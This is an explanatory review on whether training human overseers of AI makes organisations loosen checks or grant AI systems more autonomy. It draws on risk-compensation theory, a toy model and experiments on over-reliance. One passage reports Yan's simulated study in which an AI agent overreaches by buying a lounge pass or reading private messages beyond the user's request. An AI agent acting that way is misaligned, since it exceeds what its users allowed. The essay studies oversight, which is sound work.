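# Whether training human overseers of AI makes them accept riskier deployments

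## The question and what would answer it

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) watch what a system does and step in when it goes wrong. Many organisations train them, since a trained overseer should catch more mistakes. An old worry about such safety measures, best known from research on cars, is that people who feel better protected sometimes take more risk, which offsets part of the protection. If that happens with AI overseers, training could lead them or their employers to accept uses of AI that they would otherwise have rejected.

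European law gives the question some urgency. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that the EU's AI Act requires AI literacy among staff and effective human oversight of high-risk systems. If having trained overseers leads organisations to accept riskier deployments, a rule meant to lower risk could lose some of its effect. Counting how many staff had completed the training would not reveal that loss.

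Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that reads head scans for signs of bleeding and drafts a report on each one. At first a radiologist reads every scan and checks every draft. The hospital then trains its radiologists on drafts with planted errors, and they get better at finding errors. Six months later the department lets the tool send out reports on routine scans by itself, and the radiologists look only at the scans it marks as uncertain. Each step is defensible, but whether patients are safer depends on how much the radiologists improved and how many errors now go out unchecked. The training may also have had nothing to do with the decision to check fewer scans.

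Real programmes loosen human checks in stages. In Utah, an AI system from the company Legion renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician's rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent. The next 1,000 requests are reviewed intensively after the prescription is sent, with a threshold of 99 per cent, and after that only monthly random samples are reviewed. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that another Utah pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, also has three stages of physician review.

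Legion's system gets fewer checks if it agrees with doctors often enough, and the department does not mention the doctors' training in its listed conditions. The Utah case therefore includes the outcome of interest, fewer checks, but not the suspected cause. The agreement rate could also be misleading, because if physicians see the AI's decision before they form their own, a doctor who approves everything will produce a very high rate.

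### Who oversees AI, and what they decide

An *overseer* is a person whose job is to watch an AI system, check its output, and correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat this as deliberate work that an organisation has to assign people to and train them for. The decisions in their hospital examples range in scale from a radiologist overriding one wrong finding, to a governance committee restricting the tool to certain groups of patients, to a clinical lead suspending it for the conditions where it has gone wrong.

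In software, the typical decision is about permissions. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or sending email, and stop to ask their users for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. A programmer who lets an agent delete files without asking is approving all its future deletions in advance.

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to a particular use. A *riskier deployment* gives the system more autonomy, higher stakes, wider reach or less checking than before. The people who take the training often don't decide on deployment. In the hospital above, radiologists took the course, but a head of department or a committee decided that routine reports could go out unread. In such cases, any effect of the training on the decision has to pass from the trainees to the people who decide.

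### Education, certificates and assurances

"Training" can also refer to programmes that affect different beliefs. Education about risks teaches people how AI systems fail and, at its best, lets them practise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions AI literacy teaching among the proposed remedies for people's dependence on AI, along with "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on the system.

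A certificate is someone else's statement that a person is competent. A manager who has never watched that person work can see the certificate but not the skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for clear rules on the level of certification that delegated work requires.

An assurance is information about the system, such as that it passed its tests or runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment where it can do little damage). It can change what overseers allow even though it isn't about their ability. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 55.1 per cent said they were more likely to grant a request when safeguards constrained risky actions, and 82.2 per cent when the agent worked in a controlled environment. These answers are self-reported, and the behaviour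 may be sensible, since a file deleted in a sandbox usually matters less.

Teaching people about risks can make them more confident, though one might expect it to make them warier. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined the effect of explaining a language model's risks to people who use it to look up health information. Only those with high AI literacy became more confident in their decisions about when to rely on the model. Their added confidence may have been justified, and it does not necessarily mean that they took more risks.

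### Risk compensation and its look-alikes

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, traces the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars would give up some of the safety to drive more intensely. According to the article, Peltzman's results have since turned out to be wrong, but the concept is still in use. The article also distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, in which a person stops caring about risk, for example when drunk. People who compensate still care about risk, but they think they face less of it, so they accept more in exchange for something they want, such as speed.

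The effect does not always occur. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a 2000 review by Hedlund, who named four factors that determine whether it does: how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. Training is probably visible to overseers, since they are likely to remember taking the course, and a long queue of unchecked reports gives them a motive. Whether they have enough control is more doubtful, for the reason already given. Research on risk compensation has also dealt almost entirely with risks to people's own health and safety, whereas a radiologist who checks less endangers a patient. Fear for their own safety therefore doesn't restrain the radiologist, but they may also be less tempted to check less if the time saved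 goes to the hospital.

Three other things could be mistaken for an effect of training, because in each a reviewer approves more and checks less. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, and it can occur without training. Loss of skill is slower. According to the World Economic Forum article, people keep their competence through practice, and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. The third is fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. The researchers warn tool makers not to mistake repeated approval for a preference.

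Risk compensation, fatigue and lost skill differ in what triggers them and when they appear. Risk compensation should follow a change in protection, so it should appear after the course and shrink if people learn that the course did not work. Fatigue should grow with the number of prompts and ease after a rest. Lost skill should show up when people have to do the task without the AI. In an ordinary workplace all three may happen at once, so a record of rising approvals is, by itself, weak evidence for any one of them.

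*Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right. To avoid both, people need *calibration*, an accurate sense of how well they or a system perform. Most training aims to reduce over-reliance on single outputs. But a person can become much better at rejecting wrong outputs and, for that reason, agree to a deployment where far fewer outputs are checked. The training would still look successful in a study that measures only the rejections.

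### How training could lead to more accepted risk

If trained overseers accept riskier deployments, the innocent explanation is that they really are better at overseeing. We let qualified surgeons attempt operations that we would forbid to students, and we don't consider this a failure of surgical training. If the radiologists now catch errors they used to miss, the hospital may be right to give the tool more to do.

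Alternatively, a course may raise confidence more than ability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect what happens, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A course mainly addresses understanding. It does not give a reviewer more time per case or the authority to switch the system off, so a reviewer who feels ready afterward may meet only one of the four conditions.

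In the last route, the organisation accepts more risk even if the overseers' own views don't change. For example, a manager might relax some other check after seeing that the staff have their certificates. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes organisations that treat the formal presence of a human reviewer as evidence of control, even where the reviewer lacks the time, expertise or authority to do the job. Green (2022) similarly argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms give agencies a "false sense of security" about adopting the algorithms. Both arguments concern the presence of overseers, not their training. It seems likely, though this is a guess, that a certificate would strengthen the effect.

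An interview participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) comes close to stating the plan. Speaking about the energy industry, the participant wanted humans in the loop at the start and said that, "once we train" and confidence in the system builds up, it would be possible to "incrementally release the human". It is unclear whether "train" refers to the staff or the AI.

Some managers disagree. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told a panel that hospitals rely on a human in the loop for safety even though people are terrible at staying vigilant, and that this reliance is "not sustainable". The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to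 evaluate medical AI. A hospital run by people with these views would probably be less willing to accept a riskier deployment because its staff had taken a training course.

### When more risk does harm

Accepting more risk is a mistake only if it increases total harm. Total harm could easily rise or fall, as some invented numbers show.

Say the tool drafts 1,000 reports a month and 50 of them contain a serious error. Before the course the radiologists check every report and catch 60 per cent of the errors, so 20 get through. After the course they catch 80 per cent and 10 get through. That is an expected gain of 10 errors a month. Now the hospital stops checking some of the reports, and suppose the errors are spread evenly:

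| Share of reports left unchecked | Errors that get through | Share of the expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0% |
| One in ten | 14 | 40% |
| One in four | 20 | 100% |
| One in two | 30 | 200% |

The last column is the *offset*, the share of an expected safety gain that riskier behaviour cancels. At 40 per cent, the course still made the hospital safer. At 100 per cent, the hospital is no safer than before, though its radiologists have more free time, which may benefit other patients. Above 100 per cent, the course made the hospital less safe. If the hospital can identify reports that rarely contain errors, it can safely leave more reports unread than the table suggests.

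Comparing errors before and after the course is harder if the hospital also expands its use of the AI. If it checks every report but brings the tool to a second site of the same size, 20 errors a month get through again, now among 2,000 reports. Whether that is worse than before the course depends on what patients at the second site would have had instead. A slow human reading also has errors, and having no reading at all leaves problems undetected.

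### What a direct test would measure

In a direct test, researchers would choose half of a group of departments or software teams at random, all using the same AI system, and train the overseers in that half. Before and after the training, they would measure how many planted errors the overseers catch and how many they think they catch. They would then track what share of output goes unchecked, which permissions people grant, and which new uses the organisation approves. They would also measure the harm, over a period long enough for overseers to tire and their skills to fade. To separate the effect of the overseers' own confidence from that of their employer's, the researchers could tell only some of the managers which staff had taken the course.

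As of December 2026, literature searches have found no study that has done this, and no simpler study that compares deployment decisions before and after overseer training.

The closest experiment tested permission rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. Another first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in their group, participants had approved 133 on the spot.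 They did not report feeling reliably more or less in control than the others.

This result could reflect risk compensation, in which people relax because they feel protected, but Yan did not test that explanation, and the conditions differed in several ways at once. Some participants also joined late and went straight into the rule-writing group, so the assignment was not fully random. The main limitation is that nobody in the experiment was trained as an overseer. Still, the experiment shows that giving people a safeguard of their own can result in more overreach getting through, so it is worth checking whether a training course can do the same.

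## Why better training could lead to riskier decisions

There is no direct test of whether training leads to riskier decisions, so the case that it does has to start from theory. Two older theories of risk, one from economics and one from psychology, explain why people might respond to a gain in safety by taking more risk. They lead to different predictions about AI overseers. Under some assumptions, even a sensible organisation could have more disasters after good training than before it.

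### The price of risk

Sam Peltzman treated risky driving as a trade-off in which a driver who speeds gets home sooner but is more likely to die on the way. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains the argument in terms of "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. A seat belt makes a crash at a given speed less likely to kill the driver, and people usually drive more intensely when doing so is less dangerous. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules had reduced the loss a driver could expect from an accident and that drivers had responded by taking more risks.

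The drivers in this account aren't making a mistake, and they may still be safer than before. The theory doesn't predict how much of their extra safety they give up. Peltzman's own data suggested that they give up all of it, but later researchers have disputed that finding. A seat belt can be worth wearing even if drivers trade part of its benefit for speed, and Peltzman advises wearing one, as the title of Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, makes clear.

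After overseers are trained, using the AI more lets through fewer extra errors than it would have before, but skipping checks lets through more. In the hospital example, 5 per cent of the AI's draft reports contain a serious error, and the course raises the share that radiologists catch from 60 to 80 per cent. If the hospital gives the tool 100 extra scans a month and the radiologists check all the drafts, two more errors get through without the course but only one with it. If the hospital instead stops checking 100 of its existing reports, three more errors get through without the course and four with it, because the trained radiologists would have caught more of them.

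Based on price alone, a trained department should use the AI for more work, but it should not check less of that work. If it does check less, something other than price must explain it.

### A target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends on a single factor, the "target level of risk" in the population. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. If someone opens a window, the room cools for a while, but the heating then brings it back to the set temperature. The temperature changes permanently only if someone changes the setting.

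If Wilde is right, training is a poor way to prevent accidents. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, education makes people able to be safer but does not reduce the risk they are willing to take, so they use the advantage to work faster or produce more. If the hospital was content with the 20 errors a month that got through before the course, it would loosen its checks until 20 got through again. In the example of 1,000 reports, that means leaving one in four unread. Wilde's theory predicts that people eventually cancel the whole gain, while Peltzman's does not specify how large the response will be.

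The main objection is that nobody can measure the target. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, calls the theory plausible but untestable for this reason. If accidents fall after a safety measure, a defender of the theory can always reply that the target must have fallen too. Vrolix reports another objection, that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their targets. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, a pattern of behaviour that researchers can observe, from risk homeostasis, a psychological mechanism proposed to explain it. If a hospital checked less because of a course, that would be risk compensation, but it would not show that anyone had a target in mind.

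Overseers also have a harder time judging risk than drivers do. Drivers can roughly gauge their risk from near misses and news of other people's crashes, but an overseer who misses an error may hear about it months later or never. The ILO Encyclopaedia accepts that actual risk can stay away from the target level if people consistently misjudge it, just as a faulty thermometer can leave a house too hot. So even if overseers do have a target level of risk, the actual risk could settle well above it.

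### When better oversight means more disasters

A small economic model shows that people who know the risks can rationally respond to a safety improvement by taking so much extra risk that the overall risk ends up higher than before.

An organisation chooses how much autonomy, C, to give an AI system. Training improves S, the quality of the organisation's oversight. The chance of avoiding a disaster during the period is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.72. With no autonomy, the chance is 100 per cent. More autonomy lowers it, better oversight raises it, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. The organisation's payoff is C + k if it avoids a disaster and zero if it doesn't, so k measures how much better it is to operate without autonomous AI than to suffer a disaster.

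The organisation wants the highest expected payoff, (C + k) × e^(−C/S). More autonomy raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of receiving it at a proportional rate of 1/S. The best choice is where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, or no autonomy if S is smaller than k. Substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives a chance of e^(k/S − 1) of avoiding disaster. If k is positive, that chance falls as oversight improves.

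The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on autonomy and then with a ceiling of 3.

| Quality of oversight (S) | Autonomy, no ceiling | Chance of no disaster | Autonomy, ceiling of 3 | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

An organisation with very poor oversight has no disasters because it doesn't dare give the AI any autonomy. Doubling the quality of oversight from 2 to 4 makes a disaster more likely but raises the organisation's expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, so by its own standards it has chosen well. Similarly, the first aeroplanes were so dangerous that very few people flew in them, so few could die. Large numbers of deaths became possible only when planes were safe enough to carry passengers.

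The ceiling changes the result because it limits how much autonomy the organisation can grant as oversight improves. Once autonomy has reached 3, any further improvement in oversight only increases safety. With the ceiling, deployment is as safe with oversight of quality 6 as it was with quality 2, and much safer with quality 12.

Some workplaces have only so much work to give an AI. Once a hospital's tool drafts a report on every head scan, better radiologists make patients safer, as long as they keep checking the reports. But a software company can nearly always find more for its agents to do. The worry about training is therefore greatest where an organisation would like to give its AI much more autonomy but holds back for fear of a disaster. If an organisation already lets its AI do everything it wants done, training its overseers won't lead it to hand over more.

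The result also depends on k. If k is zero, meaning that doing without the AI is as bad as the disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is 37 per cent however good the oversight is. If k is negative, better oversight makes disasters less likely. A firm that would go bankrupt without its AI might be in this position, since it takes large gambles anyway. Most hospitals managed before they had AI, so their k is presumably positive.

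A weak point of the model is its first formula, in which doubling the oversight supports twice the autonomy at the same risk. This is reasonable if "more autonomy" means more scans, all of which a radiologist checks, but much less so if it means reports that nobody reads, because the radiologists' skill doesn't make those reports any safer.

In the model, the organisation also expands its use of the AI as soon as its overseers are trained. Budgets, contracts and committees slow real organisations down, and until they expand, the training makes them safer. A study that ended a month after the course would probably find this gain in safety but miss the effects of any later expansion.

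### When overseers misjudge their skill

Now suppose the organisation no longer knows how good its oversight is. The course leaves S at 2, but everyone believes it has risen to 4. The organisation grants autonomy of 3, and its real chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−3/2), or 22 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.89, which is less than the 1 it would get by giving the AI no autonomy at all. The organisation is worse off, unlike in the case where oversight really improved to 4 and it accepted a higher chance of disaster in exchange for something it wanted more.

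Underestimating S protects people. If S is 4 but everyone still believes it is 2, the organisation grants autonomy of 1 and has a 78 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Vrolix describes a model of road safety by Klebelsberg with the same logic, in which safety improves if the roads get safer by more than drivers feel they have, and gets worse if drivers overestimate the improvement. Field studies are needed to show whether real courses raise confidence faster than skill.

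The same thing can happen without exponentials. Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year, such as deleting files that someone needs, and its overseer misses 40 per cent of them, so 400 go through. Training cuts the miss rate to 20 per cent, so 200 go through. The overseer's employer then doubles the agent's workload. The agent now attempts 2,000 harmful actions a year, and 400 go through, as many as before the training.

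Now suppose the overseer believes that they miss only 10 per cent of harmful actions. They quadruple the workload because they expect that only 400 will go through, as before the course. But they really miss 20 per cent of the 4,000 harmful actions, so 800 go through, twice as many as before.

The offset expresses such results as a single number:

offset = (expected reduction in harm − actual reduction in harm) ÷ expected reduction in harm

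The expected reduction is what training would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour, which here is 200 fewer harmful actions a year. If the workload doubles, the actual reduction is zero and the offset is 100 per cent. If the workload quadruples, harmful actions rise by 400 a year, so the actual reduction is −400 and the offset is 300 per cent.

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes the same relation as actual change = (1 + f) × expected change. The offset is then −f. When f is positive, people become more careful after a safety measure and harm falls by more than expected. Evans calls f "human behavior feedback" and avoids the term "risk compensation" because it implies researchers already know why people changed their behaviour.

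The formula needs a good estimate of the expected reduction in harm. If a course's planners overrate what it teaches, harm will fall by less than they expected, and the offset will look large even though nobody took more risk.

### Four conditions for risk compensation

Hedlund proposed four conditions to explain why people respond to some safety measures and ignore others, and Vrolix gives a rule of thumb for each. The conditions come from research on roads, so they may fit offices and hospitals less well.

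People are unlikely to take more risks in response to a safety measure they don't notice, and they respond most to changes they can feel, such as better brakes. The effect of a training course is harder to feel. A radiologist whose catch rate has risen from 60 to 80 per cent may have no way of telling, because radiologists don't see the errors they miss, before or after the course. A test score would make the improvement visible to the radiologist, and a certificate would make it visible to the manager.

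To lead to riskier decisions, a safety measure also has to change how people do the task or how they feel about its risks. Whether training does this probably depends on what the course contains. Radiologists who practise until checking becomes easy are likely to feel safer. They may feel less safe if the instructor ends the day by showing them how many planted errors they missed, even though they have learned the same skills.

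People need a motive to accept more risk. A programmer who stops getting permission prompts gains an uninterrupted afternoon, and a head of department frees up staff time. Because the harm often falls on someone else, economists would call this *moral hazard*, which Vrolix defines as one party having both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another. Conscience, reputation and the threat of a lawsuit have to restrain overseers the way fear for their own safety restrains drivers.

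This doesn't necessarily make training more dangerous. An overseer who never worried much about patients was not holding back before the course, so the course can't make them much less cautious. Training may most affect conscientious overseers, who approved few deployments while they doubted themselves and approve more once they feel competent.

People whose behaviour is tightly controlled have little room to respond to training by taking more risks. A radiologist who has to sign every report can't leave some unread, though they can read faster and with less care. A programmer, by contrast, can change an AI agent's permissions in seconds. The head of department can change the signing rule for the whole hospital, but may not have taken the training.

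All four conditions are most likely to hold when the same person takes the course, sets the AI's permissions and gains the time it saves, such as a programmer with an AI agent or a doctor with a small practice. If training does lead to riskier deployments, researchers should expect to see it first among these people.

The road researcher Rune Elvik lists another factor, included in Vrolix's review: people should compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that soften the consequences. Anti-lock brakes should therefore change driving more than airbags do. In AI oversight, people would compensate more for training, which stops errors from getting through, than for a sandbox, which limits the damage. But in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, most practitioners said that a controlled environment made them more willing to grant an agent's requests. One explanation for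 the pattern on roads is that drivers immediately feel the effect of better brakes. Overseers rarely get such quick feedback from training, so Elvik's rule may not apply to them.

### When someone else relaxes

The company that builds the AI may also put less work into its accuracy if it expects well-trained overseers to catch the errors.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models both responses. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery, and can ask an AI for advice. The AI sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a plausible answer that has no reliable basis. The expert can check the advice with a little effort, and the check has some chance of exposing a hallucination. Training would raise that chance.

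When experts are liable for any harm, those who are better at catching an AI's hallucinations can accept a less accurate AI. In one illustration by De Chiara and colleagues, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert but goes wrong 30 per cent of the time, which costs 24 in damages and lost reputation. A check costs 0.2. An expert who never checks should take the risky option only if the AI's advice is right at least 68 per cent of the time. If the expert does check, the threshold falls to 64 per cent when checks expose 40 per cent of hallucinations, and to 57 per cent when they expose 80 per cent.

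Suppose the AI is right 60 per cent of the time. An expert whose checks expose 40 per cent of hallucinations always chooses the safe option, so no client is harmed. An expert whose checks expose 80 per cent takes the risky option when the AI recommends it and the check finds nothing, and a client is harmed in about 2.4 per cent of cases. By the model's standard this is still the right decision, because the expert bears the full loss from any harm and goes ahead only if the benefits are larger. The expert with better checks also keeps checking until the AI is right about 95 per cent of the time, while the other stops at about 90 per cent, which supports the point about what is lost by skipping checks.

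If the developer is liable, better training can increase the harm to clients. Suppose experts still care enough about their reputation to check the AI's advice unless it is very accurate. The developer can then build an AI so accurate that experts don't check it, or a cheaper, less accurate one that they do check. If checks catch 80 per cent of hallucinations, the developer pays damages only for the remaining fifth, so improving accuracy saves it only a fifth as much as it would without checks. As experts get better at checking, the cheaper AI becomes more attractive to the developer. De Chiara and colleagues prove that the developer may switch to it even when society would be better off with the more accurate one. At the point where it switches, its savings on development equal the increase in expected damages. Because damages equal the harm to clients, clients suffer more harm than they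 did just before the experts improved.

This cannot happen in the model if the expert is liable and customers can't see how accurate the AI is. In that case the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy, however skilled the experts are.

Safety rules can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any rule the company brings the product to a safety level of 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. A regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 8. The company knows that the specialist has to reach 8 anyway, so it stops at 3. The specialist raises the level only to 8, which leaves the product less safe than it was without the rule.

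Laufer and colleagues prove that such backfiring occurs for a broad class of cost functions, but only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached by itself. It never occurs if the rule applies to the general-purpose developer alone. Strong enough rules for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can invest without fearing that the other will do less in response. Overseers mostly work for the organisation that uses the AI, so a duty to train them falls on the specialist's side. If that duty works like a minimum safety level, it is most likely to backfire when it is weak and developers face no matching rule.

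## Experiments with people trained to check AI output

If training makes people feel protected, they might check an AI's answers less carefully and accept more of its mistakes. Researchers can test this in an afternoon by teaching one group about AI's failings, giving everyone a mix of right and wrong AI advice, and comparing how much of each kind the two groups accept. Most participants so far have been pupils, students or paid volunteers, and most lessons have been short, so the results apply only loosely to professional overseers.

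### Lessons for pupils

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer recommended by ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

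Pupils often over-relied on ChatGPT, accepting 52.1 per cent of its wrong recommendations. Those who had read the full text accepted 48.7 per cent and the others 55.9 per cent, a difference of less than a third of a puzzle per pupil that could easily be chance. The text had a clearer effect on how pupils treated the right recommendations. Its readers rejected 36.8 per cent of these, compared with 19.1 per cent in the other group. Across both kinds of recommendation, readers of the full text made the right choice 57.2 per cent of the time and the others 62.5 per cent.

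Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because the pupils should then have accepted fewer wrong recommendations as well. The pupils did accept slightly fewer, but the experiment was too small to show whether the drop was real. The researchers also excluded five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. Excluding the hastiest readers from only one group would tend to make the text look better than it was.

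The pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they were no more confident in their answers and took about as long to decide. This is weak evidence against risk compensation, and 36 pupils are too few for a firm conclusion.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

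Practice may help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging prompts, checking answers and revising prompts that didn't work. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

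The trained pupils accepted 51.5 per cent of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for pupils who had not taken the workshop. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for untrained pupils. The trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers scored slightly higher, 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

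The comparison is less trustworthy than a randomised one. Whole classes took or skipped the workshop depending on their timetables, so the 76 trained pupils may already have been better at science than the 40 untrained ones. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Accepting a weak prompt is also different from accepting a wrong answer, although it often leads to one.

### Warier or better at judging?

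People can accept fewer wrong answers just by accepting fewer answers overall. To tell whether their judgement has improved, we need to compare how much good advice and how much bad advice they accept. The table shows the difference for both groups of pupils and for *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how an AI presents its advice. Some of its participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations.

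| Experiment and group | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Puppart and Aru, full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| Clerc and colleagues, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| Clerc and colleagues, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
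| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, detailed advice | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

For the French pupils, "advice" means the suggested prompts. Their gap was wider after the workshop, which was the hoped-for result, but Clerc and colleagues could not rule out chance. The Estonian pupils who read the full text became warier without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Detailed advice had the opposite effect from the Estonian text. People accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Their decisions still improved on average, from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent correct, because the AI was right three times out of four. If the AI had been right only one time in four, people who responded to advice in the same way would have made the correct decision 49.8 per cent of the time with the overall advice and 45.9 per cent with the detailed advice.

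An organisation could easily misread such a score. If it tests its overseers on an AI that is nearly always right, the overseers who agree with it most readily will look the most skilled. The organisation might then use the AI on harder cases, where it is wrong more often and agreeing readily does harm.

### Warnings about error

Most courses for overseers include a warning that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested the effect of such a warning by itself. In three experiments, participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in tissue samples. A simulated AI gave recommendations on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of the same type.

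In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some of their 175 students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 per cent were correct, and gave a third group no figure. These groups followed the wrong recommendations 13, 20 and 29 per cent of the time, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was reliable, and only in the later part of the AI-assisted task. Assuring students that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct did not make them more careless than telling them nothing about accuracy.

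The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 participants recruited online, those who read the warning followed about 17 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 30 per cent for those who didn't. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the figures were 32 and 35 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The repeat also included a group who worked without the AI. They got only 4 per cent of the same samples wrong, about an eighth of the rate among people who used the AI after reading the warning.

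Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off to see whether people would keep making its mistakes. In the third experiment, the warned participants misjudged 15 per cent of the samples in question, the unwarned participants 24 per cent, and those who had never had the AI 6 per cent. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection against learning the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than those who had never had the AI. This evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably. The second experiment supports the conclusion better.

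Overseers can accurately judge an AI's overall reliability and still miss many of its individual mistakes. In the third experiment, participants who noticed mistakes put the AI's error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 16.7 per cent. Yet people in that experiment still followed about a third of the wrong recommendations. A department that bases its level of checking on the AI's known error rate also needs to know how many of those errors its reviewers catch.

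### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The participants most like real overseers were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave them 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent in each group did.

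The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to a random half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and the other half scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors who received the planted errors named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other half.

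The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show what effect the training had, because both groups had taken it. The course helped a great deal if the same errors would have lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, but it made doctors more vulnerable if the drop would have been only 5 points. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the researchers planned from the start to measure the effect of the errors and to require training of every participant.

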